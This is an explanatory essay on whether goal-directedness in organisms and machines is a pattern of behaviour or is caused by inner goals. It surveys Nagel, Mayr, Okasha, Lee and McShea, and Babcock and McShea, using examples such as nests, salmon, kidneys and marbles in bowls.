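# Goal-Directedness: A Pattern in Behaviour or a Cause Posited to Explain It?

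## How does describing behaviour as goal-directed differ from explaining it by a goal?

Goal-directedness is the property that makes behaviour, or a process, directed at some outcome. Biologists and philosophers have ascribed it to a salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched, a human body holding its temperature steady, a tadpole turning into a frog, thermostats, and people writing articles. They disagree about what the property is. Some hold that behaviour is goal-directed because of a feature of the behaviour itself, for example that it keeps reaching the same sort of outcome by whatever route is open. Others hold that it is goal-directed because a goal somewhere inside the animal or machine produces it.

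Take a bird building a nest. Here are three things a person watching might say about it:

- The bird stops gathering sticks when the nest can hold eggs.
- Its gathering is directed at a nest.
- It gathers because it wants a nest.

The claim that a bird stops building when the nest can hold eggs is a description. An observer could check it without any opinion about the bird's brain, by watching many birds or, better, by removing half the sticks and seeing whether the bird resumes building. The observer is looking for a descriptive pattern, meaning a feature of what a system does, across actual and possible circumstances, that one can state without saying what produces it. The possible circumstances matter because a bird that merely ran out of sticks at the right moment would have stopped at the same point. The description also reflects a choice by the observer, who picked "can hold eggs" from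 everything else true of the nest at that moment, such as its weight, and could have picked a different endpoint. Tello-Ramos, an animal psychologist at the University of Hull, asks whether a bird "knows" it has built the right nest at laying or only when the chicks fledge.

"It gathers because it wants a nest" is a different sort of claim, since it names a cause, a state of the bird that the observer has not seen. Such a want is an explanatory posit, something people suppose to exist because it would explain what a system does. The same pattern could occur without the want. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, point to research on this question. Building a nest may require only simple rules, either a fixed series of movements or reactions to local cues from the nest itself, or it may require memory and learning. The birds stop at the right point on either hypothesis.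 Conversely, a bird might want a nest but never finish one because a storm kept scattering the sticks.

The remaining description, "its gathering is directed at a nest", is ambiguous. One speaker may use it as shorthand for the pattern, while another means that a goal is at work in the bird and steers what it does. The grammar doesn't show which is meant. Woodford (2016) reports that many people object to this kind of talk precisely because it implies that the bird has a goal which "both describes and explains its behavior". The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr met the same difficulty in 1974 with a migrating wood thrush. One can say that the thrush migrates in order to escape the winter, or that it migrates and thereby escapes the winter. Mayr preferred "in order to" because "and thereby" leaves out why the bird migrates at all. He was right that it leaves something out, but the missing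 part is a claim about causes, and a reader who took "in order to" as plain description would accept that claim without noticing.

Disciplines also differ in what they mean by "goal-directed". Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the philosophers and biologists who argued about purpose in the mid-twentieth century would have counted an insect flying towards a light as goal-directed. Researchers on animal cognition use the same insect as an example of behaviour that is *not* goal-directed, because they reserve the term for behaviour that stems from a mental representation of the goal. Okasha searched titles, abstracts and keywords from 1900 to 2021 for "goal-directed" and "goal-directedness" and found 14,105 articles, only 198 of them in biology journals. Neuroscience and psychology had the largest share.

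Hill and colleagues warn against treating "goal-directed" and "having a goal" as interchangeable. Having a goal means being in an inner state that specifies an outcome and helps to bring about behaviour directed at it. Anyone who swaps the two phrases assumes without argument that everything goal-directed has a goal in that sense.

### Teleology and teleonomy

The ambiguity is much older than research on nests. Teleology, from the Greek *telos* (an end or goal), is the study of ends, goals, functions and purposes. Tugby, in *Teleology*, finds a relation of means to end in all of these, as when a bee wiggles its body to show other bees where to find pollen. But the word has two uses, which Dresow and Love distinguished in a 2023 review that Hill and colleagues build on. It can refer to a phenomenon to be explained, usually goal-directedness, or to a form of explanation, in which something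 exists or happens because of what it brings about. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright reduced this form of explanation to a formula: X exists because it does Z.

Teleology need not require the future to act on the past, though people have long complained that it does, and the formula seems to put the effect before the cause. Explanations by natural selection have Wright's form. Birds of a given species build nests because nests protect eggs. Earlier birds' nests protected their eggs, and their young survived and inherited the tendency to build, so all the causes lie in the past. Tugby also replies that a knife has the function of cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it, and a cutting that never happens cannot influence the knife from the future.

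So we can explain the nest by its end without positing anything in the bird that aims at a nest. Goal-directed behaviour and explanation by an end can occur separately in other cases too. A biologist can explain a stag's antlers by what they are for, although antlers do nothing that could be goal-directed. Many writers count the way a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature as a goal-directed process, but an engineer can explain it by describing a metal strip and a switch, without mentioning an end.

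Evolutionary biologists also use the language of wants when they give selective explanations of this kind. They say, for example, that worker honeybees eat the eggs of fellow workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha is clear that the bee does not want anything. The sentence is a metaphor for the evolutionary advantage of egg-eating, and "goal" in such contexts refers to an evolutionary function and implies nothing about what goes on in the bee. So even "it gathers because it wants a nest" is only sometimes a claim about the bird's mind.

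In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh recalled that biologists had become so wary of purposes that for a while they were prepared to say a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs, rather than that it came ashore *to* lay them. Pittendrigh thought this wariness rested on a mistake, because recognising that a system is end-directed does not imply that the end causes anything. He proposed calling all such systems "teleonomic", so that biologists could describe end-directedness without committing themselves to final causes.

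Pittendrigh coined "teleonomy" to keep description separate from explanation. In 1961 Mayr restricted the term to processes controlled by a program, chiefly a genetic one, which made an explanation part of its definition. George C. Williams, another evolutionary biologist, used it for the study of what traits are for, and the molecular biologist Jacques Monod used it for the purposiveness of living things in general, including their anatomy. Most biologists stopped using the term after the 1970s.

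Dresow and Love doubt that biology needs the word "teleology". They also think its double meaning does little harm in practice, since the context nearly always shows whether an author means the phenomenon or the explanation. Hill and colleagues, however, hold that discussions of goals still commonly conflate the two. Both judgements could be correct because they concern different words, and context may well make clear what a biologist means by "teleology" but not what the same biologist means by "directed at a nest".

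### Three questions that are easy to mistake for one another

We can ask what "goal-directed" means, how to tell that something is goal-directed, and what makes it so. Much of the dispute comes from people answering one of these questions and thinking they have answered another.

Okasha argues that the philosopher Ernest Nagel confused how we recognise goal-directed behaviour with what makes it goal-directed. In 1977 Nagel objected to Mayr's view on the grounds that nobody can observe the program that controls an organism's behaviour. He reasoned that we judge whether behaviour is goal-directed by some other means, and that these judgements are reliable, so a definition should refer only to the behaviour. Okasha replies that how we tell whether something is an *x* is at best a fallible guide to what makes it an *x*. For example, goldsmiths recognised gold by its colour and weight, and knew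 what the word meant, long before anyone knew that having 79 protons in each atom is what makes it gold.

An observer can test whether a bird's behaviour is directed at a nest by pulling out sticks and watching what the bird does. If the bird repairs the damage, that is evidence that its behaviour is goal-directed. It does not show whether the directedness consists in the tendency to repair or whether the repairing is a symptom of something inside the bird. Some philosophers think the behaviour is both the evidence for the directedness and the directedness itself. They may be right, but they have to argue for it, and the fact that we can see only behaviour is not enough to establish it.

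### Goals and functions

A goal is also easy to confuse with a function, a word that has two senses. In one sense, a part's function is what it does for the system it belongs to. Hill and colleagues use the word this way and note that biomedical researchers do too, altering or removing a part to see what happens to the process. In the other sense, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, so citing the function explains why the trait is there.

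Any kind of trait can have a function, but only behaviours and processes can have a goal. So, in Okasha's example, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, they are often the same. If a bird dances to attract mates, it seems to make no difference whether we call attracting mates the dance's function or its goal.

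Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of a behaviour and its function do not always coincide. His example was freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water over the course of a day. He said that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can establish with artificial lamps. Its function, he said, is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

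Okasha agrees that light is the main cue to which the plankton respond, but notes that oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit. Biologists have several hypotheses about how the daily migration benefits the plankton, and the leading one is that it keeps them away from predators. Wright's distinction still holds, since avoiding predators, like getting oxygen, is different from tracking light.

Okasha also restricts the distinction between goal and function. Wright had said that a function may either accompany the goal or follow from it. The goal of the plankton's movement is a certain level of light, and its function, safety from predators, accompanies that light level. The separation is less clear where the benefit follows from the goal. Gathering sticks leads to a nest, and the nest leads to surviving chicks. If selection favoured the chicks' survival, then having a nest was an advantage too,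 because it was a step on the way. Which of these steps to call "the" function is partly a matter of convention, and one can always choose the step that is also the goal. So the nest can be both the goal and the function of the gathering.

### Some terms

An intentional explanation explains behaviour by an agent's beliefs, desires or intentions. For example, "It gathers because it wants a nest" is an intentional explanation if the speaker means it literally.

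A mechanism is the organised parts and activities that produce a phenomenon. In the thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room warms and breaks the circuit that runs the heating. Beliefs and desires might be produced by mechanisms in the brain, so an intentional explanation need not conflict with a mechanistic one.

A representation is an inner state that stands for something and guides what the system does. The thing it stands for may be absent or may differ from how the state represents it. For example, a salmon can head for its home stream after the stream has dried up. If an inner state of the salmon stands for the stream, that state is a representation. Representations need not be conscious.

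A norm is a standard by which something can count as correct or mistaken. For example, a nest too shallow to hold eggs fails to meet a norm. Hill and colleagues use the notion very broadly, without tying it to consciousness, language or obligation.

A natural kind is a class whose members share a property that science can discover, not just a resemblance that we happen to notice. Okasha doubts that goal-directed processes form a natural kind. A biologist can't learn how a salmon finds its stream by studying how an injured salamander regrows a limb, and we may call both processes goal-directed only because they look to us like the work of someone with an aim.

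### The main positions

- Behavioural accounts, which began with Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow in 1943 and which Nagel later developed, define goal-directedness by persistence and plasticity: staying on course for an outcome despite disturbance, and being able to reach it by several routes.
- Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved program guides it to its endpoint.
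- The philosopher Andrew Woodfield took wanting something as the core case and extended the term to processes whose inner causes are sufficiently like wanting.
- Okasha thinks that the most promising basis for an objective property is an inner representation of the endpoint that helps to produce the process.
- Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea locate the source of direction outside the organism, in a larger field that surrounds it, such as the food sources and predators in its environment.
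- Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground the norms of behaviour in the self-maintenance of autonomous systems and treat goals as constraints on what such systems do.
- Tugby holds that goal-directedness is an irreducible feature of the world, which in many cases rests on the powers that things have here and now.
- Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and Dennett denies that any sharp line divides systems that really have such states from systems that merely behave as if they did.
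- Projectivists hold that people read goals into nature and do not find them there.
- Hill and colleagues describe goal-directedness by standards of correct and mistaken action, and leave its causes to later enquiry.

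## Can goal-directedness be defined by behaviour alone?

A behavioural definition has to identify goal-directed behaviour without words such as "want", "aim" or "intend", since those would reintroduce the inner goal the definition is meant to avoid. Modern attempts grew out of a Second World War anti-aircraft project, in which Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, reports that the device was unsuccessful, but that the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state of affairs and a goal.

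Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, turned this thought into a condition by arguing that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback. A system has feedback when some of its output comes back to it as input, and the feedback is negative when signals from the goal hold back output that would otherwise overshoot it. They reasoned that nothing can attain a goal unless signals from the goal direct it at some point. A homing missile meets this condition, but a machine that someone points at a bright object and then leaves to run does not, even if it hits the object, because no signal from the object alters its course.

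This may not be a definition by behaviour. Tugby notes that its proponents called their work behaviouristic, but Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, list it among the first attempts to identify goal-directed behaviour by its internal mechanism. An observer can move the target and see whether the missile turns, which is behaviour, but saying that it turns *because* a signal from the target reached it is a claim about causes.

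Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and R. B. Braithwaite, in 1953, proposed criteria closer to what an observer can see. Sommerhoff required a system to modify its behaviour in relation to a target so as to attain it. Braithwaite's criterion was plasticity, meaning that the system moves towards the goal under a variety of circumstances, including different environments as well as different positions in one environment. A single peck can't distinguish a real hen pecking at a grain from a mechanical hen that always pecks the same spot, where a grain happens to lie, but if the grain is moved, only the real hen follows it.

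### Nagel's conditions

Ernest Nagel, who wanted a definition by behaviour partly because nobody can observe an inner program, gave these ideas a formal statement in 1961 and came back to them in 1977. He called his account the system-property view. Its two main conditions are always relative to some particular outcome, and Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines them roughly as follows:

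- Plasticity: the system gets to the outcome from more than one starting position, or along more than one causal path.
- Persistence: for some range of disturbances, inside the system or outside it, the system compensates and so stays on course for the outcome.

A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. Neither condition contains a word like "goal", so Nagel could hope to translate talk of goals into ordinary causal language.

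Tugby also reconstructs Nagel's formal version, which goes like this:

1. Choose a state that the system is in, or can get into, and that is distinctive of that system. This is the goal state.
2. List the parts whose condition makes a difference to the goal state, and give each part a variable for its condition.
3. Find the changes in a single variable that would take the system out of the goal state if every other variable stayed the same. Nagel called these primary variations.
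4. The system is "directively organised" if, when a primary variation occurs, other parts change in such a way that the system is later in the goal state or on its way back to it.
5. The variables must be independent of one another, or "orthogonal". The value of one at a given moment must not fix the value of another at that moment.

The environment can have a variable too. And because some systems can cope with more primary variations than others, directive organisation comes in degrees.

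Nagel explained independence with the Watt governor, a device whose spinning arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the engine's supply of steam. If an engineer unhooks the governor from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. So the connection between the two comes from how the engine is assembled, and no law of nature would impose it on the separate parts.

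### Water in the blood and a marble in a bowl

Nagel's own example of a goal-directed process is the one that keeps human blood at about 90 per cent water. That proportion is the goal state, and the parts that matter include the kidneys, the muscles and the skin. If a woman quickly drank a litre of water and her kidneys kept working at the same rate, her blood would become too dilute, so drinking the water is a primary variation. Her kidneys respond by passing more water, and the proportion comes back down. When she loses water through her skin on a hot day, her kidneys retain more. The body thus returns to the same state whether the blood has too much water or too little, and it can do so in more than one way.

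The independence condition holds as well. The laws of physics and chemistry do not by themselves tie the kidneys' rate of output to the amount of water in the blood. A damaged kidney may pass very little water while the blood is dilute. The two correspond in a healthy person because of how the body connects them.

A marble at rest at the bottom of a bowl can be described as being in its goal state. If someone pushed it up the side and nothing else changed, it would stay away from the bottom, so the push looks like a primary variation. But the force on the marble changes too, so it rolls back, overshoots, swings a little less each time and settles. It does this whichever side it starts from and however often someone pushes it, within the limits of the bowl. It is therefore plastic and persistent, and would be goal-directed if those were the only conditions.

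A marble in a bowl fails the independence condition because its distance from the bottom determines the force that pulls it back. No separate part of the marble could have responded differently to the same displacement. For a small displacement *x* in a bowl whose curve has radius *r*, the restoring force on a marble of mass *m* is about *mgx*/*r*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

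Lee and McShea took systems that people already agree are goal-directed and asked how persistent and plastic those systems are. They postponed the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness.

Their measure of persistence is how much more often than chance a thing moves towards the goal:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the number of all moves, and R is the probability that a randomly moving thing would move towards the goal from the same place. On an open line R is one half, but walls change it. For example, a thing against the edge of a grid might have three possible moves, only one of which brings it nearer the goal, and then R is a third. P is 0 for random movement and 1 for a thing that never moves away from the goal.

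To measure plasticity, they plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance and fit a straight line. Plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the line's slope. A thing that always heads straight for the goal has a slope and a plasticity of 1. If each extra centimetre of starting distance adds two centimetres to the path, plasticity is 0.5.

Lee and McShea tried the measures on *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily from one end to the other. These bacteria swim straight, tumble into a random direction and swim again, with longer straight runs when the concentration is rising. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 half-second moves went up the gradient, or 52.3 per cent, which gives a persistence of 0.045. Persistence was similar in most of the channel. Plasticity was 0.714.

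They also had a person search by touch, with one finger, for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The person made 40 searches, moving along the lines of a grid. Between one and two grid units from the source, 89 of 136 moves (65 per cent) were good, compared with about 38 per cent expected by chance, which gives a persistence of 0.44. Persistence ranged from about 0.09 to 0.48 across all distances up to 12 units, and plasticity was only 0.176.

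The bacteria thus had low persistence and high plasticity, and the person had the reverse. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness may be made up of at least two partly independent things. They don't rank people against bacteria, because the set-ups were so different. The comparison is also difficult because they measured the person's starting distance in a straight line but counted the path in steps along the grid, so even a perfect searcher would often have scored less than 1. This can't account for most of the gap, since a grid path is at most about 1.4 times as long as the straight line. A thought experiment is safer support for their case for two components. One person makes tiny zigzags that nearly all bring him slightly closer to his goal, while another drifts about at random and now and then makes a long dash straight towards hers.

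Lee and McShea say that the numbers don't define goal-directedness. They give no cut-off above which a system counts as goal-directed, and the user has to know where the goal is before measuring anything. The result depends on where the goal is placed. The bacteria's plasticity was 0.714 with respect to a line across the channel that the researchers chose arbitrarily, but 0.502 with respect to another line further up the gradient. The calculation also left out bacteria that never reached the line.

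### Keeping the marble out

If the marble's bowl is filled with honey, the marble creeps down to the bottom without overshooting. Every move is then a good one, and the path is as short as possible. The marble scores 1 on both persistence and plasticity, higher than the bacteria on each. A behavioural definition must therefore either add a further condition or count the marble as goal-directed.

Nagel's independence condition excludes the marble in a bowl, but only if we divide up the system in a particular way. Nagel shows that engine speed and governor arms are independent by unhooking them. Someone could do the same for the marble's position and the force on it by flattening the bowl, so that the marble could lie anywhere with no force pulling it back. A defender can say that the governor is a working part with states of its own, while the slope of a bowl is not. That may be right, but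 then the definition relies on a notion of a working part, which we can't get from observing the behaviour.

Requiring negative feedback also excludes the marble, since a marble has nothing like a sensor. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, which apparently excludes the marble too. An attractor is a state, or set of states, towards which a system tends from surrounding states. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor, but the marble is at equilibrium there and needs no energy to stay put, whereas a body holding its temperature steady must keep using energy. But a candle flame also uses energy and recovers its shape after a draught, so this condition may include cases that many people would rather exclude.

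Tugby asks why we shouldn't accept that the marble is goal-directed to a low degree. Once outside the bowl it does not return, so the range of disturbances it can recover from is tiny compared with a homing missile's. In 1950, Rosenblueth and Wiener counted even a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed. Tugby's suggestion is the best reply for anyone who wants to define goal-directedness by behaviour alone, provided that "degree" refers to the range of disturbances and not to reliability within that range, since the marble in honey is perfectly reliable. Okasha treats the marble as a pseudo-case that a good definition must rule out. But the only evidence for ruling it out is our reluctance to call a marble goal-directed, and a theory that includes the marble loses little if it can explain that reluctance by the narrowness of the range.

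### Picking out one goal among many effects

When the kidneys pass more water, they keep the blood at 90 per cent water, keep everything else in the blood at 10 per cent, and fill the bladder. Which of these is the goal? Nagel's requirement that the goal state be distinctive of the system narrows the choice, but someone still has to judge what is distinctive. Okasha thinks the basic trouble with behavioural definitions is that what a process actually does does not determine which goal, if any, it is directed at.

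The natural reply is that an experimenter can separate two outcomes that normally occur together and see which one the behaviour follows, as Larry Wright proposed to do for plankton with artificial lamps. This test easily rules out a full bladder as the kidneys' goal, because on a dry day the kidneys retain water and the bladder fills slowly. No experiment can separate 90 per cent water from 10 per cent everything else, but it doesn't seem to matter which of the two we call the goal.

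The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a harder case, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse appears. We would say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse. It would chase a mouse if one came out, but it would go for a bowl of cream with equal determination if someone put one down. Scheffler concluded that if we define the cat's goals by what it would do, it has too many. Tugby compares the case with a foam dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because the sound would drive a bystander to tear it apart.

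A behaviourist can answer that Scheffler asked about the wrong behaviour. We need to explain the cat's crouching, so we should test whether the *crouching* changes when conditions do. If we take the mice away for a month, the cat may stop waiting at the hole, but if we stop giving it cream, it will probably go on waiting. This test can show whether the goal is mice or cream without asking what the cat wants. However, it requires facts about the cat over weeks, and it works because the cat learns. Such tests would be much harder to devise for a single unrepeated episode, such as Tugby's example of a baby crying one night while its parents sleep. Tugby thinks there should still be a fact about whether the baby was crying for milk, play or a cuddle.

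### Goals that are never reached or no longer exist

Behaviour can be directed at something that does not exist, which is a problem for behavioural definitions. A salmon swimming towards the stream where it hatched, after the stream has dried up, is as clear a case of goal-directed behaviour as any. But there are no alternative routes by which the salmon reaches the stream, because it never will, and a stream that no longer exists sends no signals. Okasha thinks the case undermines any definition in terms of feedback alone. The same problem arises with people's searches for the philosopher's stone, which never existed. Some defenders of feedback answered that the signals come from a representation of the target inside the system, but that makes an inner cause part of the definition.

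The reply closest to behaviour is to count what the system *would* do as well as what it does. If the stream were still running, the salmon would reach it from many starting points and around many obstacles. Nagel himself described the kidneys this way, saying that they would have adjusted if there had been more or less water in the blood.

Such conditionals are hard to get right. Tugby imagines a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door to get out. But it is freezing outside, and if the door opened, the dog would feel the cold and stay in. So the conditional "if the door opened, the dog would leave" is false, even though the dog's goal is to leave. We can't repair this by adding "provided that its goal did not change", because that puts the word "goal" back into the definition.

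Philosophers met the same difficulty with dispositions. A live wire is disposed to pass current to a conductor that touches it, but no current would flow if a safety device cut the power at the moment of contact. David Lewis proposed asking what would happen if the object kept the inner properties on which the disposition depends. Tugby similarly proposes that the cat at the mousehole would catch a mouse if one appeared and the cat kept certain physical and psychological properties for long enough. This handles cases in which better food distracts the cat, but not interference from outside. For example, misleading shadows might make a hawk always miss its prey without any change in the hawk. If we add "provided that nothing gets in the way", we have to say what counts as getting in the way. If anything that stops the outcome counts, the definition means only that the outcome would occur unless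 something stopped it, which is true of everything.

A less ambitious definition may do better. Some philosophers hold that an object has a disposition if it would show the relevant behaviour in a suitable proportion of cases. Likewise, the dog's pawing could count as directed at getting out if the dog would leave in most of the situations in which the door opened, so one deep freeze would not matter. "Suitable" is vague, but vagueness is less of a problem for a property that comes in degrees. Tugby notes that this proposal may be trivial too.

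Douglas Ehring argued against Nagel with the example of a bird of prey that aims to kill its victims but nearly always just wounds them. Its behaviour suggests that wounding is the goal, and comparing the proportions of woundings and killings doesn't correct that impression. A behaviourist can reply that if the bird keeps attacking the wounded animal, this persistence shows that its behaviour is directed at more than a wound. But if it flies off contented after every wound, it is unclear what makes killing the goal.

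Human goal-directedness is harder to define by behaviour than a hawk's. Someone may want to open a door but give up on seeing an intimidating lock. Okasha points out that people often pursue a goal only briefly, or drop it when their first attempt fails, so not all of their purposeful behaviour is persistent. He infers that theorists count purposeful human behaviour as goal-directed because of the conscious representation behind it. A behaviourist could reply that a person who gives up at once was only weakly directed at the goal, but this confuses how much someone wants something with how much they will do to get it when a lock is in the way.

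### Is an appeal to possible behaviour or causal organisation still a description?

"If the stream were running, the salmon would reach it" describes what the salmon would do without specifying what would make it do so. It therefore still counts as a description of a pattern, and experiments can support it just as removing sticks supports a claim about a nest. Lewis's repair goes beyond describing behaviour, because we have to say what goes on in the cat to specify which of its psychological properties must stay the same.

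Conditions on causal organisation fall between describing behaviour and positing a goal. Nagel's definition leaves open which mechanisms do the compensating, so it covers both kidneys and steam engines. But it requires that separate parts do it and that no law links the states of those parts, which an observer could not know from behaviour alone. A definition that uses this condition to exclude the marble is therefore not a definition by behaviour alone, although it still does not posit a goal.

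One can accept this and still distinguish two kinds of goal-directedness. Behaviour is *explicitly* goal-directed if it involves a representation of the goal. It is *implicitly* goal-directed if it has a causal structure called coherent dynamical convergence, which means roughly that the system reaches the same result across a range of conditions and the result is hard to disrupt. This notion is entirely causal, but a biologist can identify an instance without first deciding what it would explain. Someone studying jumping spiders, for example, can record the detours they make to reach their prey and only later look for the mechanism or the reason the behaviour evolved. However, the implicit kind probably excludes some goals, since it is hard to see how anything could be directed at an outcome that the laws of nature forbid without representing that outcome.

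Okasha is more sceptical of appeals to hypothetical behaviour. He allows that they may help, but thinks that experience with similar problems in philosophy favours giving up the "behaviorist pretence" and appealing directly to internal factors. Tugby asks whether facts about what a system would do *constitute* its goal-directedness or hold because it is goal-directed. Something must make it true that the dog would leave if the door opened. It need not be a goal, since a metal strip and a switch make the corresponding claim true of a thermostat. For the dog, the obvious candidate is that it wants to get out.

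## Can goal-directedness be defined by its cause?

If the dog would leave the cave because it wants to get out, we could define goal-directedness by that desire and treat the pawing as a sign of it. Nagel called this the intentional view. Its supporters model goal-directedness on an intelligent agent who consciously pursues a goal and mentally represents it. They count other things as goal-directed only if something sufficiently similar produces their behaviour.

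Nagel rejected the view but saw why it is attractive. If a dog paws at the door at eleven and gets out at noon, its exit can't have caused the pawing, because it hadn't happened yet. But the dog already wanted to get out at eleven, and that want, though it is about the future, can cause the pawing in the ordinary way (assuming that wants are causes at all, as the philosopher Donald Davidson argued). The want explains the pawing just as well if the dog never gets out.

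Woodfield held in 1976 that our core concept of goal-directedness involves wanting to achieve a goal. He held that we also have a broader concept, which applies to any process produced by an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. Hill and colleagues group a 1997 work by Nissen with Woodfield's account, because both refer to processes akin to human intentions, beliefs or desires.

The broader concept is meant to answer the objection, which Nagel raised, that the intentional view can't make sense of goals in organisms that lack beliefs and intentions, in parts of organisms, or in machines. Nagel didn't think broadening the concept helped. Okasha reports that even if some complex part of a tadpole's genetic material represented the adult frog, Nagel saw no useful sense in which that state would resemble a desire or a belief. Okasha thinks Nagel had a strong case.

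A defender of Woodfield could reply that the genetic material resembles a desire in one way, since it exists before the frog and helps to produce it. But if that is enough for the analogy, a lit fuse also qualifies, because it exists before the explosion and helps to produce it. The dog's desire also combines with what the dog finds out, so that the dog tries another gap if the door is stuck. If the analogy requires this too, the tadpole's genetic material does not qualify.

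The defender could also deny that the tadpole's development is really goal-directed, and say that we describe it that way only by a loose comparison with ourselves. Okasha allows that this part of Woodfield's position may be defensible, namely the suggestion that goal attributions in biology are partly anthropomorphic.

### Mayr's evolved program

Mayr wanted to count the tadpole as goal-directed without comparing it to a mind. On his account, a goal-directed process stops when it reaches an endpoint, and an evolved program, meaning a set of instructions that encodes the endpoint, guides it. The endpoint can be a structure, a bodily state or the outcome of a behaviour. For meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, it is a cell with half the usual number of chromosomes. For a swimming bacterium, it may be water with more oxygen.

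Mayr was thinking mainly of instructions in DNA, which natural selection has built up over many generations. The program exists before the process starts, so it solves the problem about time the same way a want does. A salmon's program encodes arrival at its home stream long before the salmon arrives.

Because animals also learn, Mayr distinguished closed programs, in which genes fix the instructions, from open programs, which acquired information can modify. He thought that most complex animal behaviour comes from open programs. He called behaviour "purposive" only when an animal has a mental representation of its goal and acts to attain it, and he thought such behaviour was common in mammals and birds. He treated purposive behaviour as separate from program-guided behaviour, but called both goal-directed.

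He also gave feedback a smaller role than Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had. He said feedback makes a process more precise, but the essential thing is a mechanism that *initiates* the process.

Mayr needed a way to leave out things that merely end up somewhere. *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) gives his examples of a rock that falls until something stops it and hot iron that cools. He called such processes "teleomatic", meaning that the laws of nature are enough to produce them. Nagel objected that if being automatic disqualifies the rock, it should also disqualify a clock, which Mayr wanted to include. Mayr could answer that somebody built a program into the clock. But a potter may also have shaped a bowl so that marbles roll to the middle, and Mayr would then have to explain why the arrangement of the clock's gears is a program and the shape of the bowl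 is not.

Nagel's other counterexample was the knee reflex, in which the lower leg kicks when a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap. The body's inherited organisation produces the kick, so the reflex seems to be programmed. Mayr's definition would therefore count it as goal-directed, yet few people would say that it has a goal.

Mayr could answer this in two ways. He could say that the reflex fails the endpoint condition, because the leg does not keep kicking until it achieves something. Or he could accept the reflex as goal-directed, because it helps keep a standing person's knee from buckling and only looks pointless in a doctor's surgery. The two answers can't both be right, but I find it hard to see how the example refutes Mayr when either is open to him.

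### Is the genome a program?

Okasha objects to the claim that a genetic program initiates the processes on Mayr's list. Genes are crucial causes of all of them, but a gene's activity often depends on triggers in the environment. Calling the program "open" doesn't help much, because an open program is still supposed to initiate the process. Hill and colleagues point out that a genetic program directs birdsong in some species, while in others the birds learn it. Learned songs raise a related difficulty for Mayr. He could say that the learners have an open program, but if a young bird gets its song by listening, its genes do not encode that song.

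Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, argue that genes are badly placed to guide an embryo. If genes guided it alone, every cell would need instructions about what to become, where to move and when, precise to micrometres and microseconds, and one error could set off a cascade that killed the embryo. This counts against a program that specifies everything in advance, but not against one that instructs cells to respond to signals from other cells.

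Experiments on flatworms are better evidence. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) describes work by the biologist Michael Levin, in which the experimenter removed a worm's head and tail and altered the electrical state of what remained. The worm grew a head at each end. When it lost both ends again, it again grew two heads, although its genes had not changed. So worms with the same genes can regrow towards different endpoints. Mayr could still say that normal and two-headed worms carry out the same genetic instructions under different electrical conditions, but not that those instructions encode the endpoint.

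### An inner state that represents the goal

Okasha thinks part of Mayr's idea may still hold without the program. He suggests that goal-directed processes arise partly from an inner state that represents the endpoint, and that this state is essential to explaining how they work. Like a want or a program, this representation exists before the endpoint does.

In the simplest case, the system has a state that represents the goal, compares that state with how things are, and changes how things are to reduce the difference. Okasha says that some animal behaviour works like this, but not all of it. Cognitive scientists routinely posit "sub-personal" representations, which belong to a part of the organism and that the organism may be unaware of.

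Okasha prefers the representation view to Mayr's for two reasons. First, scientists already need the notion of representation elsewhere, and it is in better standing than the notion of an inner program. Second, the representation view easily explains why human action counts as goal-directed. A person writing an article consciously represents the finished article, and conscious representations are one type of representation. Mayr has to put the writer in a separate category from program-driven behaviour, then call both categories goal-directed without a program to connect them.

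The tadpole is again the difficulty, because for the definition to cover development, some state of the genome would have to represent the frog. Philosophers have defended the idea that genes represent outcomes, but Okasha notes that it is more controversial than the idea that brain states represent the world. Babcock and McShea reject it, saying that the genes contain no blueprint or map of the adult form as a whole.

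Genes could represent a frog without being a blueprint for it, just as a recipe can represent a cake without containing a picture of one. But a defender would have to show that the genes represent the frog and don't merely help to cause it. The flatworms make this harder, because the same genes would have to represent both a one-headed worm and a two-headed one. If genes don't represent outcomes, something else in the embryo could, perhaps its electrical state, or development might not be goal-directed in Okasha's sense.

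### A field around the entity

Babcock and McShea look for the cause of goal-directedness outside the thing that moves or changes. They trace the search for an inner cause to Aristotle, who held that a bed gets its direction from a craftsman but that animals and plants have a source of change within themselves. They see genetic programs as a modern version of that inner source, and they think no such source is needed.

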